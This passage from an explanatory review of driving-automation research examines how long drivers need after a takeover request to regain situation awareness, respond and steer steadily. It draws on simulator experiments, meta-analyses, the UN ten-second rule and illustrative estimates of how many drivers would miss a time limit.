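| Peak acceleration after automation | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration in manual driving | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers given seven seconds' warning instead of five began to respond more than a second later. They braked less often, and more of them steered around the accident, whereas three drivers with five seconds made an unnecessary full stop or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Peak acceleration, which measures how hard a driver brakes or swerves, was two to three times as high in both automated groups as in manual drivers. Even drivers who took over with seven seconds' warning had higher peaks than manual drivers with five. The difference between the two automated groups could easily be chance.

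Drivers therefore did better in some respects with seven seconds than with five, but still not as well as people who had been driving. Seven seconds was the longest time budget in the experiment, so the results cannot show whether more time would have helped.

Researchers at Stanford University tested shorter warnings. Their 27 participants sat in a simulated car that drove itself at about 70 km/h. They had no other task, and most watched the road. A voice then announced that the automation was off, and they had control at once. Two, five or eight seconds later, depending on their group of nine, they reached a bend where roadworks closed the right-hand lane. Three of the nine drivers with two seconds failed to stay in the open lane: one left the road, one drove into oncoming traffic and one hit an excavator. All 18 drivers with five or eight seconds got through, and the researchers found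 no measurable difference in how steadily these two groups steered.

The same team repeated the test with 30 people who were watching a video when the automation failed. Again, most drivers with five or eight seconds negotiated the roadworks safely and few of those with two seconds did. ("Few" may overstate the problem, since the team also used it of the first experiment, in which six of the nine drivers with two seconds had stayed in their lane.)

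These experiments are good evidence that two seconds is too short, but weaker evidence that five is enough. Even if one driver in five would fail with five seconds' warning, a group of nine would have about a 13% chance of no failures. The extra three seconds raised the undistracted drivers' average comfort rating from 5.2 to 8.7 out of 10. But some drivers with eight seconds could not yet see the roadworks and wondered why the car had handed over control.

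More warning helps drivers even when they have less than three seconds. *The effects of takeover request lead time on drivers' situation awareness* (Tan and Zhang, 2022) describes an earlier experiment that gave drivers on congested motorways 1.5, 2.2 or 2.8 seconds to take over. Those with 2.8 seconds took over successfully more often than the others and reported better awareness.

### Anticipating a hazard that is still hidden

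A latent hazard is a place from which a danger could emerge but has not yet. For example, a truck parked just before a pedestrian crossing may hide somebody who is about to step out. Researchers use eye tracking to check whether drivers look at the spot where the pedestrian would appear.

*Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues, 2016) used this method to compare people who drove manually throughout with people who took over 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard. Before taking over, people spent more than a minute on a task inside the car and were told not to look at the road. The manual drivers detected nearly 40% more hazards than those who had four seconds. People taking over needed eight seconds to do as well as the manual drivers.

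The experiment tested warnings of six and eight seconds but nothing in between, so the real turning point could be at seven. Saying that drivers with eight seconds noticed hazards "as well as" manual drivers also means only that the researchers could not measure a difference. Manual driving is a modest standard for these participants, who were 18 to 22 years old, because young drivers often fail to look for latent hazards even when they are driving. An eight-second warning may restore their usual level of awareness, at which they still miss some hazards.

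*Experienced drivers are quicker to achieve situation awareness than inexperienced drivers* (Wright, Samuel and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar experiment by the same team with more experienced, middle-aged drivers. These drivers anticipated more hazards overall than the young drivers and needed less warning to reach the level of manual driving. The team had predicted this in *Are experienced drivers quicker to regain full situation awareness* (2016) because experienced drivers are generally better at anticipating hazards. The two groups also differed in age, so experience may not be the whole explanation. Either way, the eight-second figure applies to young drivers, not to drivers in general.

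A Dutch experiment found much lower scores. Fifty people played a computer game on a tablet while a simulated car drove them for about 45 minutes. They had to take over near each of eight latent hazards, none of which turned into an actual danger. One group had four seconds' warning before they had to drive, and the other had six. Drivers with four seconds looked at 29% of the hazards on average, and drivers with six looked at 47%.

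Two extra seconds of warning had a large effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen driver with six seconds of warning would do better than one with four about 77% of the time. Yet even the drivers with six seconds looked at fewer than four of the eight hazards. Nobody drove the route manually for comparison, so some of those misses may have had nothing to do with automation.

Tan and Zhang suggest another reason for the low scores. Some of the Dutch hazards moved, while those in the American experiments stayed still, and drivers may need more than eight seconds for moving hazards. This is plausible, because it takes time to see where something is going. But the Dutch team did not test eight seconds, and scores were still rising at six seconds, so they could have been much higher at eight.

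### Why hidden hazards take longer

A driver who looks up and sees a crashed car in their lane has little to work out. The car is obvious and appears larger as the driver approaches, and braking is nearly always a reasonable first response. The driver can start braking and take in the rest of the situation while slowing down.

The parked truck gives no such signal. Before passing it, the driver has to notice the truck and the crossing, understand that the truck hides part of the crossing, and predict that somebody might walk out. These are the three levels of situation awareness in Endsley's account. A driver who reaches only the first level sees a parked truck and an empty road, and has no reason to keep looking.

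Success also means different things in the two kinds of test. A driver can avoid a crashed car by swerving into the next lane without knowing whether anybody is there. Most of Gold's drivers who changed lane didn't check their blind spot, which caused no collision because the lane was empty. The two results are therefore compatible, because five to seven seconds is enough for a response that usually works, but drivers need eight seconds to recognize when that response would fail.

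The experiments also differ in what drivers had to do within the time budget. In the BMW experiment, the budget had to cover the whole manoeuvre. Going by the averages in the table, drivers with five seconds looked at the road for about 1.4 seconds before they began to brake, and drivers with seven seconds looked for about 2.2. Both are below the band's minimum of three seconds, although drivers went on looking while they braked. In the latent-hazard experiments, drivers only had to look at the right place in time. If they took 0.7 seconds to look up, a time budget of eight seconds left just over seven seconds for viewing the road, though they also had to take hold of the controls in that time.

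Telling drivers what to look for seems to save much of this time. In *Minimum Time to Situational Awareness During Transfer of Control* (2020), Knodler, Fitzpatrick and colleagues gave 21 students and other young people a six-second warning that included a picture of the hazard ahead. Before the warning, participants played solitaire, read, held a mock phone conversation or had no task. They then looked at 92% to 96% of the hazards. The distraction made no measurable difference, even though solitaire players had looked away from the road for an average of 51 seconds, compared with 12 seconds for those with no task.

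That is about twice the Dutch score with the same six seconds. The picture probably explains part of the gap, but the hazards may too, since some of Knodler's were easy to see, such as a car that pulled out and stopped in the driver's lane. Knodler and colleagues conclude that six seconds is sufficient, but concede that the result may depend on the specific warning. Drivers may have looked for the crossing because the picture had alerted them to it. If so, a glance is weaker evidence that they had understood the scene for themselves. A test can also hardly detect harm from distraction when nearly all drivers notice nearly all the hazards.

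Another simulator experiment, with 48 drivers aged 18 to 25, also suggests that a warning can direct attention quickly. A visual collision warning made drivers more likely to anticipate latent hazards, and it worked about as well when it appeared two seconds before the potential threat as when it appeared three or four seconds before.

### Leaving a motorway

Drivers get little warning of accidents and hidden pedestrians, but a navigation system can announce a motorway exit minutes ahead. Tan and Zhang wanted to know how early a car should ask its driver to take over when the takeover is not urgent. Earlier research had compared a 50-second warning for an exit with a 5-second warning for a system failure. Drivers had better situation awareness with the longer warning, but the research did not test any warning times in between.

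Thirty-one licensed drivers took part in the online experiment, and 30 provided usable data. Participants played a number puzzle on their phones until a voice asked them to take over. They then watched a video of the road and pressed the spacebar when they felt able to take control and leave the motorway safely. Each person did this with twelve time budgets between 6 and 60 seconds. The video stopped when they pressed the key, and they answered twelve questions about two nearby cars and their own speed and turn signal. The questions covered perception, comprehension and projection equally.

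Participants answered 57% to 69% of the questions correctly with time budgets of up to 14 seconds, and 67% to 84% with longer ones. Tan and Zhang conclude that the benefit of more time levels off at 16 to 30 seconds. They prefer 25 to 30 seconds after also considering how ready participants felt, how hard they found the task and how much they trusted the system.

This is two to four times as long as the 7 to 12 seconds in the Delft experiment. In an earlier account, *The Relationship Between Takeover Request Lead Time and Drivers’ Situation Awareness* (2021), Tan and Zhang attributed the difference to the harder task. Their participants had to stop playing a game, take in the exit, its speed limit and the other cars, and decide when to take over. The spoken request must also have contributed, because it lasted up to six seconds. With the shortest time budget, it was still playing when the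 car reached the exit.

The figure of 16 seconds is best treated as rough. The average score peaked at 16 seconds (84%), then fell to 67% at 60 seconds, no better than at 12 or 14. Scores stay level out to 60 seconds only after a statistical adjustment for how close to the exit people took over. Participants with more time tended to wait longer, and those who waited scored slightly higher. The kind of exit also changed with the time budget, so an easy scene could have produced the peak. Tan and Zhang left out the 35 attempts, one in ten, in which the driver pressed the key too late and missed the exit.

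Of the three levels of awareness, only perception clearly improved with extra time in this experiment. Correct answers to the perception questions rose from 60% with 6 seconds to 88% with 18, while scores for comprehension and projection showed no clear trend. Some of the harder questions, such as whether a driver in this lane needs to signal, may have depended more on knowing traffic rules than on watching the road.

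### What newer experiments have changed

More recent research has moved away from looking for a single warning time. In *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) tested time budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds with 37 drivers, who had been searching for a letter on a screen or watching for red dots. They recommend longer time budgets for takeovers in complex surroundings with no immediate hazard, and shorter ones for hazardous events in simple surroundings. This agrees with the Delft finding that busier scenes take longer to learn.

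However, this experiment is not grounds for revising the eight-second figure, because drivers faced no hazard when the time ran out. Drivers could also see a countdown, and some let it run to the end before they took over. Gomaa and colleagues judged awareness by how widely drivers spread their gaze, but a driver can look all around a busy street without noticing the crossing that matters.

Their second experiment shows another limit of time budgets, which is that more time doesn't help drivers who miss the warning. Twenty-nine drivers always had seven seconds before a collision, and the warning appeared either in their line of sight or on a tablet beside the steering wheel. They missed 18 of roughly 230 warnings, at least 12 of them on the tablet.

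Drivers do not necessarily use extra time to look around. In UK government research reported in *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, 97 people had up to 30 seconds to take over on a simulated motorway and were told to do so as soon as they felt ready and safe. They mostly watched the road and the speedometer, and rarely checked their mirrors. Some took longer than the ten seconds allowed by the rules for automated lane-keeping systems, but nobody had told them about that limit.

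Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) propose in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* that the car predict how long its driver will need to take over and add a buffer. A driver who had been watching the road would then get less warning than one absorbed in a game. The older experiments support varying the warning time, since their results depended on the driver's experience and on the hazard.

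### Which results fit the band?

| Task | Experiment | Time budgets | Result | Fit with the 3–7 s band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane at roadworks | Stanford experiments | 2, 5, 8 s | Failures mostly at 2 s; 5 s and 8 s similar | Good, but gains may end by 5 s |
| Avoid an accident ahead | Gold and colleagues | 5, 7 s | Somewhat better at 7 s, still rougher than manual driving | Partial; nothing tested above 7 s |
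| Anticipate latent hazards, drivers aged 18–22 | Samuel and colleagues | 4, 6, 8, 12 s | Equal to manual driving at 8 s | Rough |
| Anticipate latent hazards, middle-aged drivers | Wright and colleagues | 4, 6, 8, 12 s | Equal to manual driving sooner than younger drivers | Rough |
| Anticipate latent hazards, some moving | Dutch experiment | 4, 6 s | 29% and 47% of hazards seen | Gains fit; upper end untested |
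| Find a hazard shown in a picture | Knodler and colleagues | 6 s | 92–96% of hazards seen | No test of the band |
| Leave a motorway | Tan and Zhang | 6–60 s | Levels off at 16–30 s | Poor |

The evidence supports the middle of the three-to-seven-second band better than its limits. Every experiment that compared time budgets between about four and eight seconds found that more time helped in some way, even if only with comfort. No experiment in the table shows that three seconds is the minimum, because the Stanford experiment tested nothing between two and five seconds and the others started at four or later. The upper limit of seven seconds is close to Samuel's eight, and closer still after subtracting the time drivers take to look up. But it is far too short for the motorway exits, and Gold's drivers had still not caught up with manual drivers at seven seconds.

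Only Gold and the Stanford team tested a time budget of five seconds, and both used visible obstacles. The latent-hazard experiments tested four and six seconds but not five. Linear interpolation between the two Dutch results gives an estimate of 38% of hazards for drivers with five seconds.

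## How long do drivers take to act and to drive steadily again?

Drivers usually make their first deliberate input 2 to 4 seconds after a takeover request, but some take more than 20 seconds when nothing is urgent. Even with their hands on the wheel, they can need another 10 to 40 seconds to settle the car in its lane.

The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. Each of its 520 takeover times is the average or median for one group of drivers under one set of conditions. The fastest group took 0.69 seconds, and the slowest took 19.79 seconds in an experiment where the request was a 60-second countdown.

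These group figures do not show how long the slowest drivers took. In their lecture slides on the same research, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) warn that individual drivers could have taken much longer, and describe collisions as outliers in the distribution of takeover times.

Takeovers appear to be faster in real cars. In their review, Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. They see this as a sign that simulators and real cars can give very different results. But the drivers may also have differed. If they were trained test drivers watching the road, as is usual when manufacturers test automated cars, they had much less to find out than someone reading a tablet.

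### What makes drivers faster or slower

Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, so that the simulator and the kind of driver stayed the same. The table gives the average change in mean takeover time.

| Change in conditions | Effect |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s |
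| Other traffic instead of none | +0.49 s |
| A visual task with the hands free instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| A takeover request instead of no warning | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The results for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration are less certain, because each comes from five or fewer experiments.

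Holding a device delays drivers far more than looking at one. In Zeeb's study, thinking mattered more than movement, but the drivers were not holding anything.

The effect of practice suggests that many experiments underestimate drivers' takeover times. People were a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. Researchers often put each participant through eight or nine takeovers in one session and average the results, but a driver on the road might get their first request months after buying the car.

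The type of warning may matter less than it appears to in the table. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues summarize, drivers who were watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual signal, 2.23 seconds to a sound, and 1.88 seconds to a visual signal with vibration. A sound probably helps most when drivers would otherwise be slow to notice the visual signal.

The evidence on how traffic affects takeover time is mixed. In another experiment from the same review, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. But *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links higher traffic volumes to shorter takeover times. Both effects are plausible, since dense traffic gives drivers more to check but can also make them feel they must act at once. The evidence on age is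 also mixed, and Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect.

### A fast response can come before awareness

Drivers respond sooner when they have less time. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) reviewed 25 earlier studies in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*. Zhang and colleagues report that takeover time in those studies averaged 1.14 seconds when drivers had three seconds to respond, 2.05 when they had four, 2.69 when they had six and 3.04 when they had seven.

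Drivers with a shorter time budget have just as much to understand, but they skip some of the looking and thinking or put it off until they have started to brake. If drivers first look at the road after about 0.7 seconds, as in Zeeb's experiment, and make an input at 1.14 seconds, they have looked for less than half a second. In the most extreme case that Zhang and colleagues cite, participants only had to notice a bright red stop sign and brake, which they did 0.87 seconds after it appeared.

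Drivers who respond in three seconds when given a seven-second time budget might have taken four if the budget had been longer. It would therefore be circular to conclude from their response time that they need only three seconds.

Response speed can still indicate something about awareness when all drivers face the same situation. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, analysed 466 takeovers by 57 drivers, always with seven seconds before a collision. Drivers with better awareness responded sooner, and the link was strongest for reflexive responses. However, the researchers measured awareness partly by questionnaires after each takeover, so drivers who had reacted quickly may have rated their awareness higher for that reason. The link with speed also doesn't show whether better awareness leads to better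 choices.

### When nobody is in a hurry

Most experiments up to 2017 tested emergencies, but many takeovers will be routine, for example when a car approaches its exit. Eriksson and Stanton therefore asked 26 drivers to take over in ordinary motorway traffic at 70 mph, with no hazard ahead. The drivers either watched the automation or read a newspaper. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017), an article about the experiment, reports takeover times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At 70 mph, the fastest driver would have covered about 60 metres before taking over and the slowest about 800.

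Drivers who had been reading were slower on average and also varied more. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern across nearly 400 groups of drivers, with a correlation of 0.82 between a group's average time and how much its times varied (the standard deviation). Conditions that slow the typical driver therefore tend to slow the slowest drivers even more.

The average takeover time is a poor design limit. Takeover times are right-skewed, with most drivers fairly quick and a few very slow. In 14 studies that reported both figures, the average was about 12% higher than the median. In a typical distribution with that much skew, about 40% of drivers are slower than average, so a car that allowed only the average time would not give them long enough. In The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, Stanton says that designers have to accommodate "the full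 range of response times".

However, the slowest times do not measure how long people need to take over. A driver with no deadline may finish a paragraph or wait for a gap in the traffic, and the same person might have taken over in four seconds in an emergency. Zhang and colleagues call for more research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation.

### The British government study

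*Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge* (January 2025) reports the largest of the unhurried experiments described here. The research agency Lacuna ran the experiment for the British government with University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University. "User in charge" is the Law Commissions' proposed legal term for a person who sits at the controls of a self-driving car and need not watch the road, but must be fit to drive when the car signals them to take over.

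Each participant did eight drives in a simulator. In half, the car travelled at 68 mph in light traffic until it reached signs for roadworks, where the driver had to slow down. In the others, it travelled at 37 mph in a jam that then cleared, so the driver had to speed up. After two to four minutes, a beep and a visual signal prompted the participant to take over. Until then, they had been watching a film on a mounted phone, playing Tetris on a handheld one, reading a magazine, doing a puzzle, drinking water, or pretending to eat popcorn (cotton balls). In two drives they had nothing to do.

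Average takeover times ranged from about 3.1 seconds for drivers with no other task to 5.25 seconds for those using the handheld phone. The fastest single response was 0.70 seconds, by a driver drinking water, and the slowest was 24.40 seconds, by a driver with a magazine. Drivers took less than half a second longer to take over for roadworks than for the traffic jam.

Many people took control without putting away what they were using. At UCL, where touching the wheel or a pedal was enough, only 12% of those playing Tetris stopped and put the phone away before driving. At Loughborough, where participants had to say "Ready to drive" and wait for a researcher to hand over control, 83% of Tetris players did. The spoken step may have given them time to finish, although the Loughborough group was small (24 people, versus 63 at UCL) and the simulators differed. More than 90% of magazine readers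 at both sites put the magazine away.

According to the study's summary, phone activities led to quicker takeovers, but in its tables the handheld phone has the longest average takeover time at both sites. A safer reading is that people who kept hold of the phone would have been even slower if they had put it away first.

The researchers also checked whether drivers responded correctly to the scene. About 17% of drivers at UCL and 10% at Loughborough never reached the right speed for the road, which suggests that some took control without understanding why the car had asked them to. At the roadworks, the average time to reach that speed was 14 to 19 seconds at UCL and 3 to 5 seconds at Loughborough. These times are harder to interpret because some of the Loughborough averages are shorter than the takeover times there, so takeover time and time to reach the right speed can't both have been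 measured from the request.

From the request to the end of the drive, participants looked at the rear-view mirror for only a quarter of a second on average and at the right-hand mirror for about a third of a second.

### How many drivers would miss a seven-second limit?

If we assume a shape for the distribution of times, we can use the British averages and standard deviations to estimate how many drivers would be slower than a given limit. A bell curve fits badly, because it would imply that 7% of the Tetris players at UCL took over before the request. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, never goes below zero and is skewed toward long times, as takeover times are.

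For the UCL Tetris players, with a mean of 4.58 seconds and a standard deviation of 3.18, the calculation is:

```
σ² = ln(1 + (3.18 / 4.58)²)          = 0.393,  so σ = 0.627
μ  = ln(4.58) − σ² / 2               = 1.325
share above 7 s = 1 − Φ((ln 7 − μ) / σ) = 1 − Φ(0.99) = 0.16
```

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. About 16% of these drivers would take longer than seven seconds. The assumed curve has a median of 3.76 seconds, close to the 3.74 seconds the researchers measured.

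| Activity (UCL) | Mean | Standard deviation | Slower than 7 s | Slower than 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris on a handheld phone | 4.58 s | 3.18 s | 16% | 6% |
| Puzzle | 4.43 s | 2.19 s | 11% | 2% |
| Magazine | 4.33 s | 3.39 s | 15% | 6% |
| Drinking water | 3.11 s | 1.91 s | 4% | 1% |
| Nothing (traffic jam) | 3.08 s | 2.70 s | 7% | 3% |

Puzzlers were slightly slower than magazine readers on average, yet fewer of them would miss either limit, because their times varied less.

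These percentages are only illustrative. The real data had several peaks for some activities, whereas a log-normal curve has only one. More importantly, the participants had up to 30 seconds and faced no hazard, and most would have hurried if they had seen one. In the urgent experiment in dense traffic, drivers averaged 3.52 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.17, and the same calculation puts only about 1% of them above seven seconds.

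But a time budget must also leave time to slow down or change lanes. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment that compared margins of three to six seconds between taking over and reaching the hazard. Four seconds was the shortest margin that kept collisions below a chosen rate. With a seven-second budget, a driver would have to act within three seconds to keep that margin. By the same log-normal calculation, 64% of the UCL Tetris players and 63% of the drivers in the urgent experiment would take longer than that. The four-second margin comes from one set of traffic situations and would differ in others, but the example shows that the share of drivers who miss a limit depends heavily on whether it covers the first input or the whole manoeuvre.

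In eleven experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate, the researchers suggested time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, which exceed the takeover time by six seconds on average. Even these budgets may be too short, since in eight of the experiments the researchers suggested the longest budget they had tested or a longer one.

Liang and colleagues also argue that a time budget can be too long, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. They hypothesize that the relationship between time budget and outcome is an upside-down U, but they leave this for future experiments to test and don't say where the peak lies.

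### The ten-second rule

The British study partly tested a legal limit. The United Nations' 2021 rules for automated lane-keeping systems (Regulation 157) give a driver at least ten seconds to take over after a request. If the driver does nothing, the car stops itself safely. When a handover is predictable, the car must make the request early enough that it can still stop before the point where the driver has to take over. It must also pause films and games on its own screens as soon as the request appears, but this rule doesn't cover the driver's own phone, which many participants in the British study failed to put away.

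According to the study, the 2021 rules applied to motorways at speeds of up to 60 km/h. At that speed a car covers 167 metres in ten seconds. At 120 km/h it would cover 333 metres, so it would have to recognize an obstacle from twice as far away to give the driver ten seconds' warning.

In a government consultation held before Britain adopted rules on these systems, many respondents doubted that ten seconds would be enough for someone absorbed in another activity. The UCL results partly support them, since between 1% and 6% of drivers in the illustration would be too late. The consequences would be limited because the car would stop by itself. A stationary car on a motorway is dangerous, but less so than a car that nobody is controlling. Ten seconds therefore does not have to be enough for the slowest driver, although it would have to be if the automation switched off when the time ran out.

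### Driving steadily again

Drivers take control sooner than they return to normal driving. *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, by Pampel, Large and colleagues, reports that drivers in an experiment published by Natasha Merat and others in 2014 could need up to about 40 seconds to steady the car. Drivers who expected the handover steadied it sooner.

Pampel and colleagues tested whether a longer warning would shorten this period. Sixteen drivers sat in a simulated car that drove itself through a motorway jam at 40 mph. The car gave either 5 or 50 seconds' notice and kept control until the time was up. In half the drives, participants played Tetris on a tablet until the handover. The jam cleared just before they took control, and the researchers recorded the next minute of driving in five-second blocks.

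Drivers sped up sooner after 50 seconds' notice than after 5. They averaged 63.9 mph over the minute, compared with 60.7 mph, and the gap had nearly closed by the end. Pampel and colleagues take this as evidence that the longer warning improved drivers' awareness of the changed traffic. That inference is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect. Eye tracking showed no reliable difference in how widely drivers searched the road, and those with 50 seconds' notice may have just had more time to decide to accelerate.

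Lane position took longest to settle in drivers who had not been playing. With 5 seconds' notice, their side-to-side movement was still decreasing 20 to 25 seconds after the handover. With 50 seconds' notice, the only clear improvement came within the first ten seconds. The longer warning helped but did not remove the early unsteadiness. Drivers can use 50 seconds of watching the road to see where the other cars are, but they can't get used to the steering until they take over.

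Surprisingly, drivers who had been playing Tetris showed no such settling period. Pampel and colleagues suggest that the game may have kept them alert, or that the other drivers had turned the wheel to try to switch the automation off. With only 16 participants, the difference could also be due to chance.

Drivers can be unsteady and still safe. Pampel and colleagues cite earlier research in which drivers could control the car well enough with four seconds' warning, although they changed lanes in better time for a lane closure when they had eight. The 25 and 40 seconds measure the return to a driver's normal steadiness, a stricter standard than staying on the road.

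### Hazards, mental load and fatigue

The time drivers need to complete a takeover after their first input depends heavily on the hazard. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had 38 drivers take over in a simulator because of either a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped there or a crashed vehicle in the left lane. The researchers timed the drivers from their first input until they had stopped, changed lanes or passed the hazard. When drivers had no other task, this took an average of 15.1 seconds for the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds for the crash, in addition to takeover time.

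Drivers also braked harder and more often for the pedestrian. They may have taken longer because they were being careful and waiting to see what the person in the road would do, so the longer time doesn't prove that they found the pedestrian harder to understand.

Mental load made little difference. Before some takeovers, drivers held a conversation or did a memory task in which they compared each item they heard with the one two places earlier. Neither changed the average duration by as much as one second for either hazard, but the estimate for the memory task is too imprecise to rule out an effect of more than two seconds in either direction. Drivers rated takeovers after the memory task as less mentally demanding than takeovers after no task, perhaps because driving felt easy by comparison.

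The evidence on fatigue is weaker. Wang and colleagues had people watch 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving before a takeover request, which was sometimes accompanied by the smell of peppermint. Technical problems left them with 33 of 54 planned takeovers, and they present their results only as ideas for further research. They also had no comparison group of fresh drivers, so they can't show how much fatigue adds to takeover time. The best available figure is the 1.19 seconds that Zhang and colleagues found for drivers whose eyes had been closed but who were not necessarily tired.

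Having nothing to do but watch the automation may make people drowsy. In a 2015 experiment that the British study cites, 27% of participants who supervised the automation showed signs of drowsiness, compared with 6% of those who watched videos or read on a tablet.

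## Does better situation awareness lead to better decisions?

People with better situation awareness tend to make better decisions, but the link is weak. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between measures of awareness and task performance. If scores follow bell curves, the person with the higher awareness score in a random pair would perform better about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

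The Delft researchers tested this link directly in a second clip experiment. Watching for longer than three seconds improved people's knowledge of the traffic but hardly improved their choice of manoeuvre.

### Choosing first, rebuilding later

In *Take over! A video-clip study*, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) extended the method of the 2017 experiment by ending some clips just before a crash and having participants choose how to respond.

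The 32 participants were students aged 22 to 29, all but three of them men. They watched 28 clips lasting 1, 3, 6, 9, 12 or 20 seconds, again from a car in the middle lane of a motorway. Twelve clips showed no hazard. In the other 16, which lasted at most nine seconds, a car ahead had stopped or braked to a standstill in the participant's lane. Other cars blocked the left lane in four of these clips, the right lane in four, both lanes in four and neither in four. When each of these clips ended, the stationary car was about 20 metres away, too close for braking to prevent a crash.

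Participants then had five seconds to choose between evading left, evading right, braking only, and not taking over. The right answer was to steer into a free lane, or to brake if both lanes were blocked. They rated the danger and reconstructed the scene in a top-down view only after choosing.

### More time improved knowledge more than choices

After one second of viewing, participants chose poorly. With 3 to 9 seconds, they chose correctly about 95% of the time when there was no hazard and 75% to 80% of the time when there was one. Lu and colleagues point out that the second task was harder because, although the stationary car was easy to see, participants then had to choose the right response from three options.

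The table shows the same kind of effect sizes as for the 2017 experiment, but for clips with a hazard. Positive numbers again mean that people did better with the longer clip, and an effect has to reach about 0.54 to be significant.

| Measure (clips with a hazard) | 1 s to 3 s | 3 s to 6 s | 3 s to 9 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choice | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Number of cars | 1.28 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
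| Distances | 1.76 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Relative speeds | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.78 |

Between 3 and 9 seconds, people became clearly better at counting the cars and judging their speeds, but their choices barely changed. Their choices improved from 1 to 3 seconds, but this could be due to chance, as the improvement was significant only when there was no hazard (an effect of 0.68).

Extra time may still help people decide. Lu and colleagues think their participants gained so little from it because the cars blocking the left or right lane became apparent only near the end of the clip. Someone who watched for nine seconds therefore saw the decisive information for hardly any longer than someone who watched for three. Decisions may depend on how long people have after the relevant facts become visible, and the experiment didn't vary that.

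None of the three awareness measures improved significantly between 3 and 6 seconds, with or without a hazard. This supports the 2017 experiment, which used different clips and found similarly small gains in these measures between 3 and 7 seconds.

### Most wrong choices were cautious

Participants made 388 correct choices in the 512 trials with a hazard. The published counts show what happened in the other 124:

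| Response | Trials |
|---|---|
| Braked although a lane was free | 76 |
| Saw no need to take over | 18 |
| Steered towards an occupied lane | 16 |
| Did not answer within five seconds | 14 |

Lu and colleagues call braking ineffective but reasonable, because it makes the collision less severe. Their participants steered towards another car in only 3% of trials. The absorbed drivers in Zeeb's study did this much more often, but they had been looking away from the road, while Lu's participants had nothing to do but watch.

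### Choosing correctly without reporting the other car

Lu and colleagues found that participants who made fewer speed errors when rebuilding scenes also chose better, but they found no such link for errors in the number of cars or their distances. The correlation between a participant's share of correct choices and their errors was −0.43 for relative speeds, 0.01 for the number of cars and −0.07 for distances.

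Speed may matter more because the cars in the neighbouring lanes were slowing down or speeding up. A participant who noticed this could predict which lane was about to close, whereas knowing the number of cars on the road would help little in deciding where to steer. However, with only 32 participants, the true correlation for speed could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to −0.7, and moderate correlations for the other two measures are also possible. Each person's accuracy was also a rough measure, because it came from only 28 choices. Chance alone could produce a spread (standard deviation) of up to 7 percentage points between equally able people, and the actual spread was 10.

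Lu and colleagues also ran an analysis limited to cars close to the participant's own. When the left lane was blocked and the right one free, participants correctly chose to evade right 90 times. In 31% of those cases, the scene they then rebuilt had no car in the left lane within 15 metres of their own. Participants who chose wrongly in these clips placed a car there slightly more often. The researchers see this as a disconnect between awareness and decisions.

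The same data suggest that people knew more when they chose than they later reported. In the clips with one lane blocked, about 75 correct choices to steer came from people who later did not place the blocking car nearby. If they had been guessing between left and right, about as many people should have steered the wrong way, but only four did. A habit of overtaking on the left, one explanation Lu and colleagues offer, can't account for this because the clips with the right lane blocked mirrored those with the left lane blocked.

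Participants may also have needed to know only that the lane they chose was clear. When they correctly steered away from a blocked lane, they left the space beside them in their chosen lane empty in about 95% of reconstructions. Some may have done this to match the choice they had just made. But if they did see that the lane was free, they had the awareness the decision required, and the full reconstruction tested them on many details they didn't need.

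### A hazard narrows attention when time is very short

Lu and colleagues had reasons to expect that adding a hazard would either improve awareness or reduce it. A hazard might improve awareness by giving the scene a meaning, as chess experts remember positions from real games better than random ones. Or it might hold people's attention so firmly that they missed everything else. Psychologists call a similar effect "weapon focus", in which witnesses to a crime look at the weapon and notice less of the rest.

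The second effect appeared only in the shortest clips. At the end of the one-second clips, 10% of participants were looking in the rear-view mirror when there was a hazard, compared with 48% when there was none. Participants also made larger errors in placing the cars when there was a hazard. In clips of three seconds or more, the hazard made no significant difference to any of the awareness measures, although participants rated the scenes with a hazard as much more dangerous.

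A one-second clip began with the stationary car less than 50 metres away. Participants with longer clips could check the mirrors before the car became an urgent threat, and about half were looking in the rear-view mirror around one second in. The harm from narrowed attention may therefore depend on when the threat appears as well as on total viewing time. A sudden threat late in a long viewing period could still draw people's eyes away from everything else, but they would already know something about their surroundings. People in real danger might also stay fixed on the threat for longer than students watching an animation.

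### Choosing takes time too

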